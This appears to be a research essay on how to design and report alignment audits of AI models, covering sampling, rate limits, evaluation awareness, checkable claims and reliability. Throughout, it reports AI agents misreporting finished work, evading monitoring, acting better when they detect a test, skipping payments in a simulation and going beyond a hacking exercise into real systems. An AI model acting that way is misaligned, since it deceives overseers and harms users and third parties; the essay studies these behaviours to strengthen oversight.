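| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated scenarios | Anything a researcher can describe, including dangers that have never occurred | Lowest, because a model writes the users and often the tools |
| Replayed real sessions | Tasks that people already give to models, plus a few invented turns | High until the invented turns begin |
| Monitored deployment | Ordinary use in its natural proportions, with few extreme situations | Complete for the users in the sample |
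| Training records | Very large numbers of training tasks | Real training, which differs from real use |

Simulation is the only practical way to see what a target does when a user asks for help with a coup, but real use is better for studying common faults. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organization Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. With this many sessions, chance would move a 2% rate by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. Whether the rate applies to other programmers is less certain, since people who publish their sessions may work differently from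 people who don't.

Rare faults turn up only after extensive real use. The worst behavior that Anthropic's internal monitoring caught from Opus 4.8 was milder than the worst from Mythos Preview, but Anthropic says this may be because its staff had used Opus 4.8 less. The monitoring covered test sessions as well as ordinary work, and the attempts to get past a network filter happened during tests, so the figure of less than 0.01% for those attempts is not a rate for ordinary work.

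Replayed sessions are realistic because they come from real use, but they also fix the target's earlier actions. For the Opus 4.8 audit, Anthropic added 23 scenarios that start from real sessions that a screening model had picked as good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. An assessor can see what the target does with such an opportunity, but not whether it would have reached that position on its own. Training records, which Anthropic searched for leads, contain far more material, but only on tasks the developer chose for training.

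A large set of transcripts can still leave out the ones that matter. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so even a perfect reading of the transcripts searched in July would have produced the wrong count. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found no further incident of similar severity.

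### Rates and worst cases

To estimate how often a behavior occurs, a developer needs a random sample from a defined population, such as last month's coding sessions. Anthropic's audit mostly uses a purposive sample, chosen to elicit problems. It includes some routine use, but many of its scenarios involve attempted misuse or give the target opportunities to misbehave.

Prose easily blurs the difference between how a model behaves in an audit and how it behaves with the public. Anthropic says that models will still "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", including attempts to develop weapons. "Occasionally" refers to scenarios that researchers wrote to be difficult, with an investigator that could keep trying, but a reader may think it refers to requests from members of the public. How often real users would get such help depends on how many ask and how persistent they are, which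 the audit doesn't measure.

Rewinding widens the gap. If a target gives in during 1% of conversations and the investigator can try 30 independent conversations per session, the investigator will succeed in 26% of sessions. A judge that reports success in "about a quarter of sessions" is correct, but a reader who then expects one conversation in four to go wrong overestimates the failure rate by a factor of 25.

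The mix of seed scenarios also affects the scores. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a model's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behavior, and that number is "largely arbitrary". Doubling the share of seeds about flattery would roughly double a model's average flattery score, even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

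Even comparisons between models can mislead if someone chose the cases based on how one of the models behaved. Anthropic built a test for made-up tool results by keeping the prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed, and acknowledges that this makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it should relative to other models. An audit that replays sessions in which an older model did damage has the same problem, because a new model would avoid some of that damage by chance alone.

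### What zero cases can rule out

The most reassuring claim in a profile is often that the assessor never saw a certain behavior. In the Opus 4.8 audit, for example, Anthropic saw no individual failure that posed a significant risk of losing control of the model.

Let p be the probability that a session contains the behavior. The probability that none of n independent sessions contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with finding no cases, at 95% confidence. This limit is about 3/n for large n, or 0.12% for 2,600 sessions.

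But the sessions are not fully independent, because both investigators worked from the same scenarios. If they always elicited the same behavior from the target, the second session on each scenario would add no information, so n would be 1,300 and the limit would rise to 0.23%. The right limit is probably between 0.23% and the figure for fully independent sessions. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 behaves more consistently than less capable Claude models across differently worded versions of the same situation, which moves the limit closer to 0.23%.

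The limit can be much higher if few scenarios offered an opportunity. If only 100 of the 1,300 scenarios gave the target a realistic chance to copy itself to another server, the evidence comes from 200 sessions. The limit for situations of that kind is then 1.5%, or 3% if the two sessions from each scenario count as one. Anyone who reports zero cases should also report how many sessions could have produced one.

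All these limits hold only for situations like those in the sample. Strictly, they require scenarios drawn at random from some population, and a list that researchers write by hand is not a random sample. The 0.12% is therefore best read as the limit that would hold if the list fairly represented the situations that matter and the judge missed nothing. Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 independent sessions, and repeat runs of the same 1,300 scenarios would not count as independent.

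### Tests that the target recognizes

This arithmetic also assumes that the target behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Evaluation awareness threatens that assumption, and therefore Kane's extrapolation step.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways of measuring whether a target recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also used both on an early version of Opus 4.8. The first is to count how often the target mentions, unprompted, that it may be under test. Opus 4.8 did so in 26% of sessions in one sabotage evaluation and 1% in another. The second is to ask the target to tell tests from real use. Opus 4.8 reliably distinguished AISI's evaluations from real sessions, so a target that doesn't mention being tested may still be able to tell. It also told real sessions from synthetic reproductions of the same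 tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. (Guessing would score 50% on an equal mix.) Since the tasks were the same, the clues were presumably in the way the sessions were written.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its audit. At the end of each transcript, it asked Opus 4.8 how likely the session was to be synthetic, and it compared the answers with those for 89 real sessions in which staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Opus 4.8 easily separated fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more trouble with sandbox sessions that began with a real transcript, but these were genuine for almost their whole length. Anthropic also notes that a malicious model could easily do badly on this check on purpose.

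Anthropic calls the result concerning but is somewhat reassured that Opus 4.8 made only a relative judgment. The model might, for example, give simulated sessions a 10% chance of being synthetic and real ones 2%. Those ratings would separate the two perfectly, even though the model rated both as probably real. This is a fair point about the model's beliefs, but a model could still act on the difference in probability.

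Anthropic also cites an earlier study of Mythos Preview's internal activity, which found no hidden reasoning about tests in most interactions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the research, reports such reasoning in about 29% of audit transcripts. It adds that the clear cases in which the model wrote about being tested came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from scenarios designed to suggest a test. Extreme scenarios matter most to a decision about severe risks, so an average over the whole audit gives too much reassurance.

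### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Anthropic's remaining reason comes from an experiment on Opus 4.8 itself. Researchers steered the model, meaning they altered its internal activity while it ran. They recorded this activity on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and on a similar sentence about an AI having a conversation. The difference between the recordings gives a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". They made two more directions, for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed, and pushed the model away from each of the three in 200 audit scenarios.

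Opus 4.8 then mentioned tests less often and behaved moderately worse. It more often deceived users, cooperated with misuse and left out important facts. In the scenarios where these behaviors increased most, the model often identified a problem while reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. Behaviors that had been almost absent, such as seeking power, remained rare. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

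The size of the effect is hard to measure. Steering reduced the quality of the model's output, and steering along unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also made behavior worse, though by less. Some of the worsening may therefore come from general damage to the model. But the three directions may capture only part of the model's awareness, in which case the true effect is larger. Steering can work when researchers know what they are looking for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then used steering to make it behave in a test as it did with real users.

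In its later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did, again with only modest effects on behavior so far. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. But according to cheema, awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice in 32% of Opus 5's audit transcripts, 36% of Opus 5.5's, and 43% of Mythos 5.2's. If a model improves on the audit while it gets better at recognizing the audit, the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

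If an audit finds misbehavior in 1% of sessions, and the target recognized the test in 43% of sessions and never misbehaved in those, the rate in the other 57% is about 1.8%. Applying that rate to every session would be a small correction, but it would be accurate only if the sessions in which the target recognized the test were otherwise like the rest. If the target mostly recognizes the extreme scenarios, where the temptation to misbehave is greatest, the correction could be much larger.

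### When recognition does not improve behavior

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a target look better. BrowseComp tests models on finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Vending-Bench simulates a retail business, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

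Fable 5 was right that nobody would lose money, so its conduct is weak evidence about how it would treat real customers. But a target can also be wrong about what is real. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test.

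More runs of the same kind may not settle such a dispute. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem formally, comparing a model that behaves well everywhere with one that behaves well only when it detects a sign of a test. If every test contains the sign, both models produce the same transcripts, and no finite number of transcripts can distinguish them. Any regular difference between tests and real use, such as prompt layout, can serve as the sign, even if it is unreliable.

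Researchers can learn more by changing only what the target believes about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it measures a change in behavior, which neither a count of remarks about testing nor a realism score can do. The result also bears directly on the newest system card, because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

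The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 fits two other findings from 2026 that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognize a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. A developer therefore can't assume the effect it measured on one model will hold for the next. Bad behavior in tests can be misleading too. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some of it to models performing what researchers seem to be looking for.

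### What realism measures have achieved

Audit designers can remove some clues that a scenario is a test, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obvious bait. Other clues are part of the scenario itself. A scenario about stealing a model, for example, has to contain a model worth stealing, and the target may reasonably suspect a test for that reason alone.

For the second version of Petri, Anthropic tried to reduce the avoidable clues in two ways. It rewrote the seeds with more background, so that the investigator had less to invent, and added a classifier that checks each of the investigator's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks implausible. On Claude models, the two together cut awareness by a median of 47%. The rewritten seeds alone cut it by 22%, and the classifier alone by 37%. These figures cover only awareness that the target put into words, and Anthropic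 had no concrete evidence about unstated awareness. In Meridian Labs' current version, the classifier is off by default.

Several targets took less unprompted initiative in the new, more realistic scenarios. Researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave came later and among more mundane material, so some targets missed them. An assessor could easily mistake this for restraint, so it has to check that the target noticed the opportunity before crediting it with resisting.

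*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two further ways to make audits realistic. In the first, the investigator drafts a message, the target criticizes its realism, the investigator revises it, and the target picks the more realistic version. In the second, used for coding tasks, the researchers run the target inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt and tools are genuine. To measure realism, they show a model an audit session beside a real one and count how often it mistakes the audit for the real session. The drafting method tripled this rate for Opus 4.8 and two other models and halved their expressed awareness of being tested. The rate still stayed below 50%, the level expected if the model could not tell the sessions apart. The method also relies on the target to judge realism honestly, which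 a model disposed to detect tests might not do.

With more realistic sessions, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better, so there is no standard correction to apply to older audits. Using the same computing power to let the investigator explore more branches of each conversation turned up more bad behavior but produced less realistic sessions. A developer looking for faults to fix should probably use the computing power for more branches, and one that has to predict behavior in real use should use it for realism.

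Sometimes the available sessions cannot support any conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

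## Writing claims that a reader can check

An assessor can read the right sessions and still leave the evidence out of its report. For example, someone who reads "This model rarely misreports its own work, and corrects itself when asked" can't tell how many sessions the assessor read, what it counted as a misreport, or where to find one.

### The running example, rewritten

A checkable claim gives the behavior, the conditions in which it occurred, its frequency with a denominator, any known exceptions, the assessor's confidence and the transcripts that support it. Suppose the 300 sessions in the running example were a random draw from 5,000. With a few invented details filled in, the claim could become:

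> The target's closing report contradicted the tool output in 6 of 300 simulated programming sessions drawn at random from 5,000 (2%; 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). Five of the 6 came from the 40 sessions in which the tests ran for more than ten minutes. The simulated user questioned 4 of the 6 reports, and the target corrected all 4 (95% interval for the correction rate 40% to 100%). Nobody has tested whether the target also withdraws true reports when a user doubts them. Confidence in the counts is high because the assessor compared every closing report with the logs, but confidence that the rates hold in real use is low. The misreports are in sessions 31, 78, 112, 159, 204 and 266, and the target corrected those in 31, 112, 159 and 266.

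A reader who doubts the count can now open session 31 and compare the closing report with the log. The claim is only that the two texts contradict each other, so she doesn't have to guess whether the target meant to deceive anyone.

The sessions with slow tests may matter more than the 2% average, because the target misreported in 12.5% of them and in 0.4% of the others. But the assessor noticed this pattern only after finding the six cases, and part of it could be luck. A fresh sample of sessions with slow tests would show whether it holds.

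The new version is about ten times as long as the old one. A profile with 60 such claims would be about 7,500 words long, and few people would finish it. The assessor can put a short sentence first, such as "misreported results in 2% of sessions, mostly where tests were slow", and attach the rest for anyone who wants to check it. Petri's judge already does part of this when it cites the messages behind its scores.

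### What makes a comment useful

Medical educators have studied which written comments help the people who receive them. In *Does what we write matter?*, Gulbas, Guerin and Ryder (2016) gave 22 medical students 62 comments that supervisors had written about earlier students. Each student sorted the comments into helpful and unhelpful piles and explained the choices in an interview. The researchers then grouped the comments that students tended to put in the same pile.

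| Type of comment | Students who found it helpful | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific examples of what the student did or could change | 81% | 306 |
| Terms from the grading form, without examples | 49% | 151 |
| Encouragement to keep up the good work | 37% | 107 |
| Impersonal fragments, such as "was always punctual and prepared" | 13% | 91 |

Students found critical comments as helpful as praise. When Gulbas and colleagues asked them what makes a comment helpful, 82% used the word "specific".

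However, the students were reading about strangers, so they couldn't know whether the specific examples were true. They would probably have put an invented anecdote in the helpful pile too. A detail from a busy supervisor is some evidence that she was there and paying attention. But a language model can easily generate detail, so its details count as evidence only when a reader can trace them to a transcript.

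Useful comments are also scarce. Anderson, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms*, collected every such form for one class of residents in each of three programs (one in internal medicine, two in anesthesia). Two researchers coded 3,767 comments and classed 71.2% as irrelevant because they lacked specifics or just listed adjectives. Only 246 comments (6.5%) were both critical and relevant, or about four for each of the 58 residents over three or four years of training. Critical comments were relevant more often than praise was (45% against 26%), but supervisors seldom wrote them. The scores on the same forms were no more informative, since fewer than 1% were below the expected level.

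None of the three programs had trained its faculty to write comments. Sekar, Ehrenberger and colleagues (2024), in *What/Why/When/Where/How Framework and Faculty Development Workshop*, tried such training in a one-hour session. The framework asks supervisors five questions:

- What behaviors did you observe?
- Why do they reflect the resident's performance?
- When in training did you observe them?
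- Where did you observe them?
- How can the resident improve?

Before and after the workshop, 33 faculty members wrote evaluations of residents shown in short videos. Two members of another program's competency committee scored these evaluations and a sample of the participants' real ones, without knowing which were written before the workshop. The scale ran from 6 to 24, and the two raters agreed well (an intraclass correlation of .83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Average scores rose from 12.4 to 15.5 on the videos, but only from 13.7 to 15.0 on real evaluations, which were available for 17 participants. In the real evaluations, context was the only component that clearly improved, and it accounted for nearly half of the gain. Sekar and colleagues had no control group, so they can't rule out that the faculty would have improved without the workshop.

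Supervisors forget frameworks when they get busy, but a developer can put one into the assessor's instructions and reject any claim that leaves a field empty. The assessor may then fill the field with a guess, so the instructions should accept "not known" as an answer. The framework also needs new questions about how often the behavior occurred and when it failed to occur.

### Faint praise and hedges

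Vague words can still carry information if writers and readers understand them the same way. In *Reading between the lines*, Ginsburg, Regehr and colleagues (2015) asked 24 hospital physicians to sort residents into four categories, from outstanding to unsafe, using only supervisors' comments. In interviews afterwards, the physicians said they had read "good" and "solid" as warnings. Some dismissed praise for hard work as something supervisors write about everyone. Verbs such as "improving" counted against a resident because they implied an earlier weakness.

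The physicians seemed to share what *Reading between the lines* calls a "hidden code", but they didn't always decode comments the same way. They found it frustrating not to know who had written a comment, since some supervisors use superlatives freely and others never do. The neurology program directors interviewed for *Moving Beyond “Outstanding”* (2026) had the same trouble with summaries of medical students' work. One said that "the word good is one of the worst things that you can say". Some directors also worried that supervisors who don't know the code accidentally harm their students.

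Hedges are even less informative. In *Hedging to save face* (2016), Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues analyzed 637 comments on first-year residents and found hedging throughout, whether the residents' ratings were high or low. They suggest that supervisors hedge to save face for themselves and the resident, so a reader who takes each hedge as a sign of doubt will often be wrong.

A model's hedges are even less likely to have a settled meaning. Supervisors at one hospital read each other's comments for years and can pick up the local conventions. A language model has learned from the writing of many communities with different conventions, and its later training may have rewarded a cautious tone regardless of the evidence. It may write "appears to" because the transcripts conflict or only out of habit. A reader used to letters of recommendation may also take "generally honest" as a warning,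 even if the assessor found no dishonesty.

Developers can measure whether an assessor's hedged claims are less likely to be true than its other claims. They could collect 200 claims with "appears to" and 200 without it, and check them all against the transcripts. If 90% of both groups are true, the phrase gives readers no information about a claim's accuracy. If 70% of the hedged claims and 95% of the others are true, the phrase is informative for that version of the assessor with those instructions.

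### Errors between transcript and prose

A specific, well-cited claim can still misrepresent the transcripts. This section separates four kinds of error because each needs a different check.

| Error | In the running example | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented event | A seventh misreport that no transcript contains | Opening the cited transcript |
| Overgeneralization from a true event | "Corrects itself when asked", based on four corrections | The denominator and the conditions |
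| Omitted exception | No mention of slow tests | Reading transcripts that the claim doesn't cite |
| Cause asserted without evidence | "It misreports because it wants to finish quickly" | An experiment that changes only the suspected cause |

The best evidence on how often models make such errors comes from coding agents' reports on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of a random sample of 435 reports. The paper also classified 339 claims from a separate set of real sessions, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, usually by claiming more than it had finished or checked. It had misreported observations in 13%, given faulty technical explanations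 in 12%, and credited evidence to the wrong thing in 8% (a claim could belong to more than one group). Somebody had noticed each of these 339 errors, so quiet omissions are probably more common than the shares suggest.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to connect to, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would give the test result, mention the stand-in and say that startup in the real program had not been checked. They recommend that every claim of success include the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever is still unverified.

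Misattributed evidence is a particular danger in profiles. One agent announced that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. An assessor could similarly describe a training snapshot as if it were the released model, or blame the target for a message that the investigator model had inserted under the target's name. The cited event is in the transcript, so a quick look at the citation may not reveal the mistake.

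Hedging every claim would hide what the assessor had established, even though it would avoid many of these errors. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out. They propose giving evaluators three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges, to test whether the evaluators score the faithful report highest.

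### Why the target's own summary is a poor source

An assessor with thousands of long sessions to read may want to rely on the target's closing reports. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with the logs of what agents did in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues drew on the same public collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

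On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session contained 59 actions and the median report made only four claims. The share of omitted actions was not a useful warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later had to change or remove the agent's code.

An agent's report matched the log fairly well when the agent followed its stated plan. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work (a rank correlation of .55). The measure is coarse, because it reduces each plan, log and report to a sequence of six types of action. Even so, an assessor that relies on closing reports will probably describe the target as more orderly than it was.

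One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but its log showed only that it had inspected existing work. An assessor should therefore cite the log for claims about what the target did, because the closing report is evidence only of what the target told the user.

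### Auditing a sample of claims

Suppose a profile has 60 claims. A reader checks 20 of them, chosen at random, against the transcripts and finds that one is wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%. This interval describes how often the assessor is wrong when it writes claims of this kind. For this profile, with 40 claims unchecked, the corresponding range is 1 to 12 wrong claims out of 60.

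A profile with 12 wrong claims would be a poor basis for any serious decision, so 20 checks are enough for an engineer looking for leads but not for a release decision. A random draw also gives trivial claims the same chance of being checked as important ones. It makes sense to check every claim that the decision depends on, then sample from the rest to learn how careful the assessor was.

A model used to check claims can miss many that are unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then coded 99 of them by hand. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, but the hand coding supported only 36%. Of the 63 claims that the hand coding found unsupported, the model flagged 26. An audit with that checker would miss more than half of the unsupported claims and make the profile look much better than it is.

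Better instructions help a model find more unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a set of reports with the records behind them and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had identified. When they had the same model check each claim for the kinds of error in their classification, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Anyone who audits a profile with a model should measure the model's miss rate in the same way, on claims that people have already checked.

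Even a perfect audit of this kind can't find what the profile leaves out, because the reader samples only claims that the assessor wrote. If the target deleted a user's files in three sessions and the profile never mentions it, all 60 claims could still be true and the audit would find no errors. An assessor could improve its audit result by leaving out everything difficult.

To find omissions, a reader has to draw transcripts at random, note whatever would matter to the decision, and only then look for it in the profile. If she reads the profile first, she will tend to notice what it describes. This takes much more reading, because a fault that occurs in 2% of sessions has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 30 random transcripts and an 87% chance in 100.

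### The judge's recap of 2025

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example of a risk assessment whose supporting material included a model-written account. Anthropic argued, partly from automated audits, that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. An appendix lists the auditor's prompt, the judge's prompt, a recap written by the judge, and transcripts. Anthropic gave METR all of these in the exact form it had used, but published only "similar materials" through Petri. The recap is not in the public report, so the public can't check it against the transcripts.

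METR could have made that comparison, because it received sample data from the alignment assessments as private evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the data but doesn't assess the recap. Anthropic based its trust in the evaluator models mainly on "dozens of hours of human review", which indicates the amount of effort but not how often the reviewers disagreed with the models.

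The same report contains a better example of checkable prose, in which Anthropic quotes passages from its earlier Claude 4 system card and adds notes in brackets. The system card had warned that in certain scenarios Opus 4 would "frequently take very bold action", such as locking users out of systems. Anthropic now adds that models take extreme actions "tens of percent of the time" in some simulated scenarios. In another note, it explains that its finding of little sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, came mainly from reading the model's written reasoning. This lets a reader see that the method would probably miss a model that underperformed without writing about it. The notes supply rough frequencies and sources, though a reader would still need denominators and transcripts to check them.

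Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR suggested defining complexity, for instance by task length. METR also wanted the report to identify critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. An assessor model could mark its claims in the same way, so that an auditor would know where to begin.

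### What to disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for AI test results, because readers often can't trace an overall claim to its evidence or see what a report omits. The record is designed mainly for benchmark results. Anyone who publishes a narrative assessment should also disclose the following.

- **Assessor model and version.** Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich name a dated version of the model they used, since a provider can change the model behind a general name. Without the version, nobody can repeat the assessment or apply what others have learned about that assessor's errors.
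- **Prompt.** Readers need the full text, including any definition of words such as "rare". An instruction to be balanced or constructive can soften every claim in the profile.
- **Material read and left out.** This covers the number of sessions, how someone chose them, and any parts that the assessor skipped or that did not fit into its input. For redactions, Anthropic's 2025 report is a good model, because it marks each one where it occurs.
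- **Discarded drafts.** If each draft has a 30% chance of leaving out a particular fault, a developer that generates five independent drafts has an 83% chance of getting at least one without it. The number of drafts and the reason for choosing one therefore belong in the record.
- **Human edits.** An editor can correct a false claim or turn "often" into "sometimes", and the finished text looks the same in both cases. Publishing the model's original beside the edited version lets readers see which happened.

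## Measuring whether independent assessments agree

Checking a profile against the transcripts shows whether its claims are true, but not whether the assessor would have made the same claims if the developer had run it again, reworded its instructions or used a different model. If a serious fault appears in one run's profile but not in the next, the two profiles could lead to different decisions about the same target, even if every claim in both is true.

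### How prose can have a reliability

Researchers can have several readers each rank the same narratives from best to worst or sort them into levels, then compute how closely the results match. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between trainees. *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* (Bloch and Norman, 2012) explains it in terms of signal and noise. A value of 1 means the variation is all signal, and 0 means it is all noise.

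Reliability therefore depends on which models are compared. If ten models are equally honest, any difference between their honesty ratings is noise, and the reliability is zero even if every assessor is nearly right. A developer who wants this kind of reliability coefficient has to assess several models, and should include some that are as similar to each other as the ones it must choose between.

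For a single target, coders can compare the claims that different profiles make. Suppose two assessors each write a profile, and a coder checks both against a list of 50 possible faults. Each profile mentions ten, and five appear in both. The profiles agree on 40 of the 50 faults (the five that both mention and the 35 that neither does), or 80%. But two assessors who each picked ten faults at random would agree on 68% on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Someone who reads only one of these profiles misses half the faults in the other.

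### Readers of the same text

In the best-known medical study of this kind, *Using "Standardized Narratives" to Explore New Ways to Represent Faculty Opinions* (2012), Regehr, Ginsburg and colleagues interviewed 19 physicians, who each described an outstanding, a problematic and an average resident they had supervised. The researchers used these 57 descriptions to write 16 composite profiles, each a little over half a page long. Another 14 physicians at three Canadian medical schools then sorted the profiles into as many levels as they liked and ranked them.

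The physicians used three to eight levels, but they largely agreed on the order. Although the readers received no training, the intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.86 for ranks and 0.81 for levels. Regehr and colleagues conclude that physicians have a fairly consistent idea of good and bad performance, and that forms with a separate scale for each competency may make their evaluations look inconsistent.

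However, the profiles ranged from residents the readers called exemplary to residents they called unsafe, and it is easy to agree on extremes. The correlation for ranks fell to 0.63 among the top eight profiles, 0.64 among the bottom eight, and 0.55 among the middle eight. A developer choosing between two snapshots of the same model faces a task more like ranking the middle eight.

In *The hidden value of narrative comments for assessment* (2017), internal medicine specialists from outside the program read supervisors' comments on two cohorts of first-year residents in Toronto, each with just under 50 residents. They ranked the residents in sets of 15 or 16 using only these comments. The reliability of the rankings was 0.85 for one cohort and 0.91 for the other with four rankers per set, and 0.60 and 0.73 with a single ranker.

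Other rankers saw only the comments from each resident's first three evaluations. A single ranker's reliability was then 0.66 and 0.60, so for the first cohort it was slightly higher than with a full year of comments. A program could use these early comments to spot residents who need help. But three evaluations surely give a less complete picture of a resident than a year's worth. The coefficient barely reflects this because it measures how far rankers agree about the comments they read, even if those comments are an incomplete record.

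In both studies, everyone who ranked a set read the same text. Two supervisors who had watched the same resident might have written quite different comments, and neither study's coefficients account for that. This makes them hard to compare with coefficients for scores. Sherbino, in *Assessment Literature (from the last 12 months) that every CE should read*, summarizes a study of 903 evaluation forms for 63 residents, in which the scores had a reliability of about 0.5 over nine rotations. That figure reflects how much a resident's scores changed from one rotation to the next. Because the 0.85 for comments reflects only how much readers differed over a fixed set of comments, it doesn't show that comments are more reliable than scores.

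If ten engineers read one model-written profile and all rank the target third out of eight, the profile is clear. To learn whether its content is reliable, the developer needs to have a model write a second profile of the same target and compare the two.

### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory splits the noise into its sources, so that an assessor can see which one to reduce. For narrative assessments of models, one useful version of the coefficient is:

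G = V(target) / [V(target) + V(assessor)/a + V(scenario)/s + V(rerun)/(a × s × r)]

V(target) is the variance from real differences between targets. V(assessor) is the variance from assessors ranking the targets differently, and V(scenario) is the variance from different targets doing better in different situations. V(rerun) is the remaining variance, including changes from one run to the next. The letters a, s and r stand for the numbers of assessors, transcript samples, and runs per combination of assessor and sample.

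Suppose the variance is 0.40 between targets, 0.15 between assessors, 0.30 between samples and 0.15 between reruns. One narrative then has a reliability of 0.40. Running the same assessor ten times on the same transcripts and combining the results raises the reliability only to 0.46, because reruns reduce only the last variance. Having three assessors each read the same four samples once takes 12 narratives and raises it to 0.74. These variances are invented, but a developer can estimate real ones from a pilot in which several assessors read several samples from several targets.

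Bloch and Norman warn that if an exam always uses the ten most common clinical situations, a good result shows only that the student can handle those ten. To draw conclusions about a wider range of situations, the examiner has to pick the ten at random from that range. Similarly, an audit that uses the same scenarios every time will produce stable results, but partly because no other scenarios are tested.

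The table lists five things that a developer can vary, one at a time, to see where its profiles are unstable.

| Vary | Keep the same | What a difference may reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices as it writes) | Everything else | Claims that appear or disappear by luck |
| Wording of the prompt | Definitions, transcripts, assessor | Claims that depend on how the developer phrased the request |
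| Transcript sample | Prompt, assessor | Too few sessions, or behavior that depends on the situation |
| Assessor model | Prompt, transcripts | One model's habits or blind spots |
| Reader | The finished profile | Words that people understand differently |

A new prompt should keep the old definitions, because a difference between two profiles that define misreporting differently is no sign of unreliability.

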